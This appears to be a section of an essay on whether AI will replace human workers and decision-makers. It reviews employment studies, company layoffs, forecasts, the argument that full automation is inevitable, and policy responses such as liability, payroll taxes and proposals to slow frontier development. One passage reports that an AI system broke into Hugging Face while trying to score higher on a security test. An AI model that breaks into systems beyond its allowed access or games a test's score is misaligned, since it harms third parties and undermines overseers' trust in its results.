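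Agents show a clearer trend. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening, which Drexler would call monitoring.

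AI companies delegate a great deal of their own work to AI agents. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its coding agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*). It also said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. Taken literally, the ratio would mean that agents were doing about three-quarters of all workdays. That wouldn't mean they had replaced three-quarters of the staff, because a company with cheap agents runs many experiments and tests that it would never have hired anyone to do.

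METR estimates that since October 2025 AI capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. A doubled pace fits either hypothesis, because researchers who kept their jobs may have become twice as productive, or agents may have done the additional work with little help from them.

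### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest sign of replacement in employment data is among people starting their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of American 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they don't present this as a general loss of jobs.

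The first version of their research, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), used payroll records covering millions of workers from ADP, a company that processes wages for many American employers. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compared young and older workers at the same firms to remove the effect of anything that affects a whole firm equally, such as a bad year for sales. In the occupations ranked highest, they found a 13% relative decline in employment for the youngest workers, while employment of older workers held steady or grew. As the replacement hypothesis predicts, the losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and the researchers found no similar decline where people used it to augment their work.

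The 19% gap compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with that of their peers in less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. The same gap would appear if employment had fallen by 14% in exposed jobs and risen by 6% in the others, or if it had stayed level in exposed jobs and grown by about 23% in the others. Some of the missing workers may never have been hired, like the beginners affected by the fall in postings for claims adjusters. Others may have found work in less exposed occupations.

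The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. French employers can't easily dismiss permanent staff, so they may have adjusted by hiring fewer beginners. Or they may have hired some beginners on temporary contracts instead, in which case AI would have replaced less work than the figures for permanent hiring suggest.

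Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This is the best reason to doubt that AI explains the whole American gap, since something else was evidently making it harder for young Canadians to find work. Interest rates, for example, rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had expanded while borrowing was cheap stopped hiring. The comparison within firms accounts for some of this, but it doesn't account for a firm cutting junior programmers because it wants fewer new products.

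Even a large effect on beginners would barely show in national figures. If 8% of an economy's workers are aged 22 to 25 and a fifth of them are in the most exposed jobs, a 19% shortfall in that group would equal about 0.3% of total employment. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw growing evidence in September that the American labour market's recovery had regained momentum, but the youth figures could still be correct.

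There is also some evidence of new work. *Work at the Frontier*, a study by OpenAI with Upwork published in November 2026, found that clients were combining skills in new ways and asking for AI in more kinds of projects. AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies profit from the idea that AI creates work for freelancers, and budgets for some projects can grow while the number of projects elsewhere falls. The finding still counts against the prediction that few new tasks would appear, but it covers people who use AI, not those whose clients now use AI instead of hiring them.

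### What companies report and what they can demonstrate

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees surveyed separately expected a 0.5% increase.

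The survey is good evidence against large job losses up to early 2026, but it could easily miss small ones. A cut of 0.7% at a firm with 50 employees is about a third of one job, and an executive who leaves a junior post unfilled may not attribute that to AI. The executives also used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, so some of them may not have known how it was affecting work at lower levels of the firm.

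A few companies have attributed very large job cuts to AI. In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 jobs, nearly half of its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI tools allowed a much smaller team to do more, and the share price jumped. But Block had roughly tripled its staff between 2019 and 2022, so it may have had more people than it needed even without AI. Investors tend to prefer a company that is ahead in using AI to one that hired too many people, so executives have a reason to emphasise AI when they explain cuts.

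To show that AI caused its job losses, a company would have to show that AI now does the work of those who left, to an acceptable standard. Travelers comes closer than Block because it published the share of claims that software can process without an employee, but its figures don't connect particular lost positions with particular systems.

Some companies found that they still needed people after giving work to AI. In 2024 the Swedish payments firm Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again, though it kept the assistant. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then apologised and offered the workers their jobs back within weeks. The staff's union said call volumes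 had been rising.

In both cases, managers acted as though the Advantage premise were true, then found that it was false for part of the work. But both companies were using systems from 2024 or 2025, so the same decision might turn out differently with a newer one, such as the Travelers voice agent. The reversals more clearly show that managers were ready to replace people on thin evidence, which supports the Incentive premise.

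### When forecasters expect AI to outperform professionals

The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming AI reaches this level this century.

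The assumption makes the dates sound earlier than they are. Someone who sees an 80% chance that AI reaches the milestone by 2100, and whose median date is 2050 if it does, thinks there is only a 40% chance that it happens by 2050. The milestone also requires AI to master every occupation, so AI could outperform professionals in most office jobs many years earlier. On the other hand, the milestone covers only what AI is able to do, not how long employers would take to use it.

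The institute polled its panel in April and May 2026. Since then, AI has solved several famous problems in mathematics, and the best score on Epoch's office tasks has risen from 65% to about 82% in a month. Forecasters asked today might well choose earlier dates. But no model has passed any of those office tasks, and AI's results at work are less impressive than its results in mathematics, which is a reason not to move the dates too far.

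### How little anyone measures decisions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns labour. Most of what the public knows about decisions delegated to software comes from cases that went badly. Lawsuits and journalists revealed how Michigan's MiDAS and the American military's Maven system were used. If an agency delegates decisions to software that makes few obvious mistakes, lawsuits and press investigations are less likely, so the public may not find out.

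Anthropic's study of agents found some sign of human involvement in 73% of the actions it examined, though this can mean anything from careful review to a click. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But about half of the activity was software engineering, where a programmer can usually undo a bad change. A refused loan or a denied benefit is harder to undo, and the person it affects usually isn't the one watching the agent.

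Counting how often people overrule AI wouldn't show how many of its mistakes they catch. For example, a bank's staff might reverse 1% of the loan decisions its software recommends. They may be catching every mistake if the software is wrong 1% of the time, but they are missing at least four out of five if it is wrong 5% of the time. To find out which, the bank would have to have people judge a sample of the decisions again without seeing the software's answer, and then track what happened to the borrowers. That is expensive, and a bank whose staff were accepting every recommendation would have little reason to publish the result.

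## Whether the move to full automation can be stopped or redirected

The No restraint premise is that nothing effective prevents replacement. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, go further in *The future of AI is already written* and argue that nothing could prevent it. They claim that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose, and that attempts to steer this process can only delay it.

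### The case that full automation is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues begin with cases of simultaneous invention, which they take as evidence that inventions appear soon after they become possible. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

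Societies with no contact have arrived at similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer from this that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

Barnett and colleagues also examine past attempts to restrict technology. Catholic monarchs failed to control the printing press, smugglers took British machine designs abroad despite an export ban, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Governments did restrict nuclear power, but people could burn coal or gas instead. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can't forgo a technology that quickly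 gives its adopters an overwhelming advantage. They think AI is such a technology, because a machine could in principle do any task, and a country that refused it would soon fall far behind.

### Inventing a technology and using it

All this is better evidence about which technologies appear than about how people use them. The filings by Bell and Gray suggest that somebody would have invented the telephone in the 1870s, but the telephone network became largely a private monopoly in the United States and a government service in Britain. Whether employers use a capable AI system to replace their staff or to assist them is also a question about use.

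Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, offers the Aztecs themselves as a counterexample, because they put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals. Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, replies that carts pushed by people would still have helped. He adds that builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two millennia. Barnett and colleagues could answer that Mexico eventually adopted wheeled transport, but people who lived during a delay of several centuries never had the technology.

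A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out technologies that nobody tried to invent. GPT-4 came so soon after the hardware it needed partly because people had chosen to fund AI research before it made money. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return.

### Cloning and the bomb

Human cloning seems to contradict the thesis, because it has been technically feasible for about a generation and no country has developed it. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a meaningful advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence against the thesis.

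Drago objects that this makes their position impossible to refute, because they can count any technology people develop as confirmation and say that any technology people don't develop had no decisive advantage. He would be right if adoption were the only evidence of an advantage. But cloning's advantage can be judged separately. A cloned child takes about 20 years to grow up, so a country would predictably wait a long time for any benefit. A fair test would judge a technology's advantage before looking at whether people held back.

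Nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues themselves call the better test, are mixed evidence. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Treaties, inspections, alliances and the fear of retaliation have limited the spread and use of a weapon with enormous military advantages, although they didn't persuade any great power to give it up. This history supports the claim that somebody will develop a powerful technology, but counts against the claim that everyone who could benefit from using it will do so.

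AI may be harder to restrain than nuclear weapons, because using it saves employers money and because a trained model is a file that people can copy. But training the strongest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track more easily than they could track encryption software.

Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use "may be possible". This is a large concession because the No restraint premise also requires rules on use to fail, and their essay offers little argument that they would. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, says the argument ignores the possibility that humanity could get better at coordinating. Arms control is one such improvement, though slow and partial.

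### Whether faster automation would be good

Barnett and colleagues separately claim that full automation is desirable, so people should hasten it. They expect it to bring great material abundance, cures that extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. That conclusion doesn't follow from inevitability, since death is inevitable too and few people want to hasten it. Even keller, who calls himself a technodeterminist, writes in *Water Above the Ocean* that their essay gives no evidence or argument for this claim.

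In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz thinks the disagreement depends largely on when superintelligence arrives. In an April 2025 podcast, two of the founders estimated that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive between 2040 and 2045. Mowshowitz accepts that automating ordinary work sooner could make sense if superintelligence is that far off. If it is near, the training data used to do so could also make models more generally capable and leave less time to prepare. He also objects that the founders seem happy to hand AI control over nearly all resources, and he doubts that people could keep the capital they are supposed to live on once their wages are gone.

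Progress in 2026 makes the founders' late date look less likely, which strengthens his objection. But their point about cures is serious. Aguirre argues that humanity can wait until AGI is safe and that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year wait would exclude a great many people. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much the extra time reduces the risk of something worse.

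### What restraint might cost

In *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, the economist Tobias Sytsma (2025) estimated how much growth a country might give up by keeping AI as a tool. In his Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In his Agent World, AI can do the work of both by itself, and companies can make as many copies as their computing power allows. He ran a growth model for 2025 to 2045 many times with different assumptions.

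Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, and by 2.6 points in the median simulation. The report puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three to nearly four times the size of Tool World's. A few simulations with explosive growth raise the average growth gap considerably. A steady gap of 2.6 points would make Agent World's economy only about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

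Sytsma treats these results as an upper bound on what agents could add. Agent World assumes that developers have solved safety and alignment, and the model leaves out transition costs and who gets the money. In Tool World, tools add only about 0.2 points to annual growth, partly because the model defines tools in a way that leaves research limited by human population growth. Aguirre expects far more from tools, so the two writers disagree about the economics as well as the danger.

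The median figures give only moderate support to the warning that a country without full automation would quickly fall far behind. A country that allowed only tools would have an economy about 88% as large as an otherwise identical rival's after five years, and 60% as large after 20. If it switched to agents after the first five years and then grew as fast as its rival, it would stay about 12% poorer. Many governments would accept that loss to avoid a disaster, but fewer would if they thought the rival might use its larger economy against them.

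### Limiting systems that combine all three properties

Aguirre wants governments to prevent the development of systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once. He describes what to build instead in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human. He would allow systems with one of these properties fairly freely, and those with two only with much more care. People would make the key decisions, and any autonomous system would come with a guarantee, consisting of a numerical estimate of how likely it is to fail and a reason to believe it. He hopes mathematical proofs could eventually show, for example, that people can always shut a system down.

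This limit would protect human decision-making more than jobs. Aguirre expects it to prevent many agents from taking over whole jobs, but he still thinks "huge labor displacement" is probable over a period of years. He therefore also proposes some form of universal basic income or assets, and royalties for people whose data trains AI. The limit has also become harder to apply, because he judged tools manageable as long as they stayed comparable to the best systems of early 2025, and companies now sell much more capable agents.

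His wider plan includes caps on computing power and legal liability that is heaviest for systems with all three properties. Liability can discourage careless automation. In the earlier invented example of claims handling, keeping the employee was cheaper than switching to software when each mistake cost $2,000. But if customers bear $1,500 of that and the insurer only $500, a claim costs the insurer $35 with the employee and $31 with the software, so it automates. A law that makes the insurer pay the full $2,000 gives it a reason to keep the employee.

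Once software makes fewer mistakes than the employee, liability law favours replacement. Courts don't normally compensate someone for losing a job to a machine that works properly, so liability does little to prevent replacement by design. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability can't ensure safety by itself, because companies' incentives don't match the public's.

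A country can make companies liable for harm within its borders without waiting for other countries to act, but if it bans AGI, it is still exposed to whatever others build. Aguirre partly answers this problem by arguing that AGI would take power from its owner, so a country would gain nothing by winning the race to build it. He also proposes building controls into advanced chips. The United States has more scope than most countries to act first on this, since American companies design most of those chips.

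### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Aguirre also heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published a much broader appeal against replacing people, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), in March 2026. Its preamble warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then "in most jobs and decision-making roles". Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that a coalition wrote the declaration's 33 principles in several workshops and ratified them in New Orleans.

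Its supporters, who rarely agree on anything else, include former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, evangelical leaders and the American Federation of Teachers. So far, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed. Microsoft's Suleyman also signed, despite his February forecast about office work.

The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. They also want off-switches, independent review of highly autonomous systems before development, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

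The principles are weaker on labour than the preamble is. They call for shared prosperity and for democratic support before AI transforms work, but none stops an employer from replacing its staff. One principle is that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", but a chief executive who replaces a department with software has made that choice. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, seems to have noticed the gap. It added a statement that nobody should concede that AI adoption is inevitable, and asked for stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how companies develop and introduce AI.

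In a poll of 1,004 likely voters for the campaign, 80% preferred human control with strong oversight and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. This isn't surprising given how the alternatives were worded. The 69% support for a ban on superintelligence until it is proven safe is more telling, though a poll can't show how many of those supporters would vote on the issue or pay higher prices for it. Signing the declaration isn't binding, so companies can support it without changing their products. One country could turn the declaration's principles on children, labelling and liability into law, but the ban on superintelligence would need several countries.

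### Changing what employers pay

Governments could also make replacement less profitable. The simplest reform is to stop taxing workers more heavily than machines. An aircraft mechanic costs an airline about $85,000 a year with payroll tax and $79,000 without it. If a machine could do the same work for $82,000 a year, replacing the mechanic would save the airline money under the present rules, but not if the payroll tax were abolished. A country could make this change alone, because cheaper labour gives firms no reason to leave, though it would have to raise the lost revenue some other way. But if the machine cost $40,000 a year, the airline would buy it with or without the tax.

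Public procurement could encourage what Acemoglu and colleagues call pro-worker tools. The AFL-CIO's institute wants governments to set an example in the AI they buy. A government could, for instance, favour software that helps nurses do more difficult work over software that reduces the number of nurses. No competitor can undercut a public hospital that chooses the first kind. But agencies still have budgets to meet, and a Michigan agency automated its fraud decisions to save money. Governments can also use their buying power to remove limits on AI, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

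A high enough automation tax could in principle preserve any job. But in the five-firm example of Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the tax that corrects the lost sales is only 28% of a wage per task. If AI cost 30% of a wage and were easy to install, firms would pay that tax and automate everything anyway. Keeping the workers would take a tax of more than 63% of the wage. A single country could probably sustain such a tax much better for work that has to be done locally, such as nursing, than for accounting or programming, which firms can buy from abroad.

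### Attempts to slow AI development

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that AI may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow AI progress, because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown.

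Safety problems can still lead to a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a security test. Altman then said AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to protect itself.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Anthropic then delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help develop more capable ones. *We Must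 Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that would make all leading companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first. Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, estimated what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest model to estimate delays to superintelligence separately in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

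| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

A 14-day wait achieves more than a six-week delay because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping with the next one later than it otherwise would, so the delays add up, though not to years, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The six-week delay affects only one training run, and Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the January run can presumably use better methods than a November run would have.

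This makes it hard to tell how much Anthropic has sacrificed. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the pause puts Anthropic a full six weeks behind, two such delays would use up nearly all of a three-month lead. If it sets Anthropic back only a few days, the company has given up little and the field has barely slowed. One commenter wondered whether the company was just moving on to the next stage of work on models it had already trained. Another pointed out that it was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a bigger sacrifice.

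A country faces the same difficulty as a company. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States could use its lead to slow down a little, but after that it would need China's cooperation.

### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence to 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China. Several companies in different countries would scale up slowly and publish everything except their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that outsiders could check their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six writers, told Axios that it was worth recommending even to an audience that would probably not listen. In a later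 post, *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project accepted that starting with domestic regulation might be good.

The agreement would depend on verification, since neither country would hold back for long if it suspected the other of cheating. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic similarly wants the leading labs to take part in any pause and to show credibly that they have slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. Amodei notes that the White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is a small start, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

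Even a successful agreement on superintelligence would leave employers free to replace people with less capable systems, but it would make the change easier to absorb. If about 2.5% of workers retire each year, as in the earlier calculation, about a third of today's workforce would retire before 2040.
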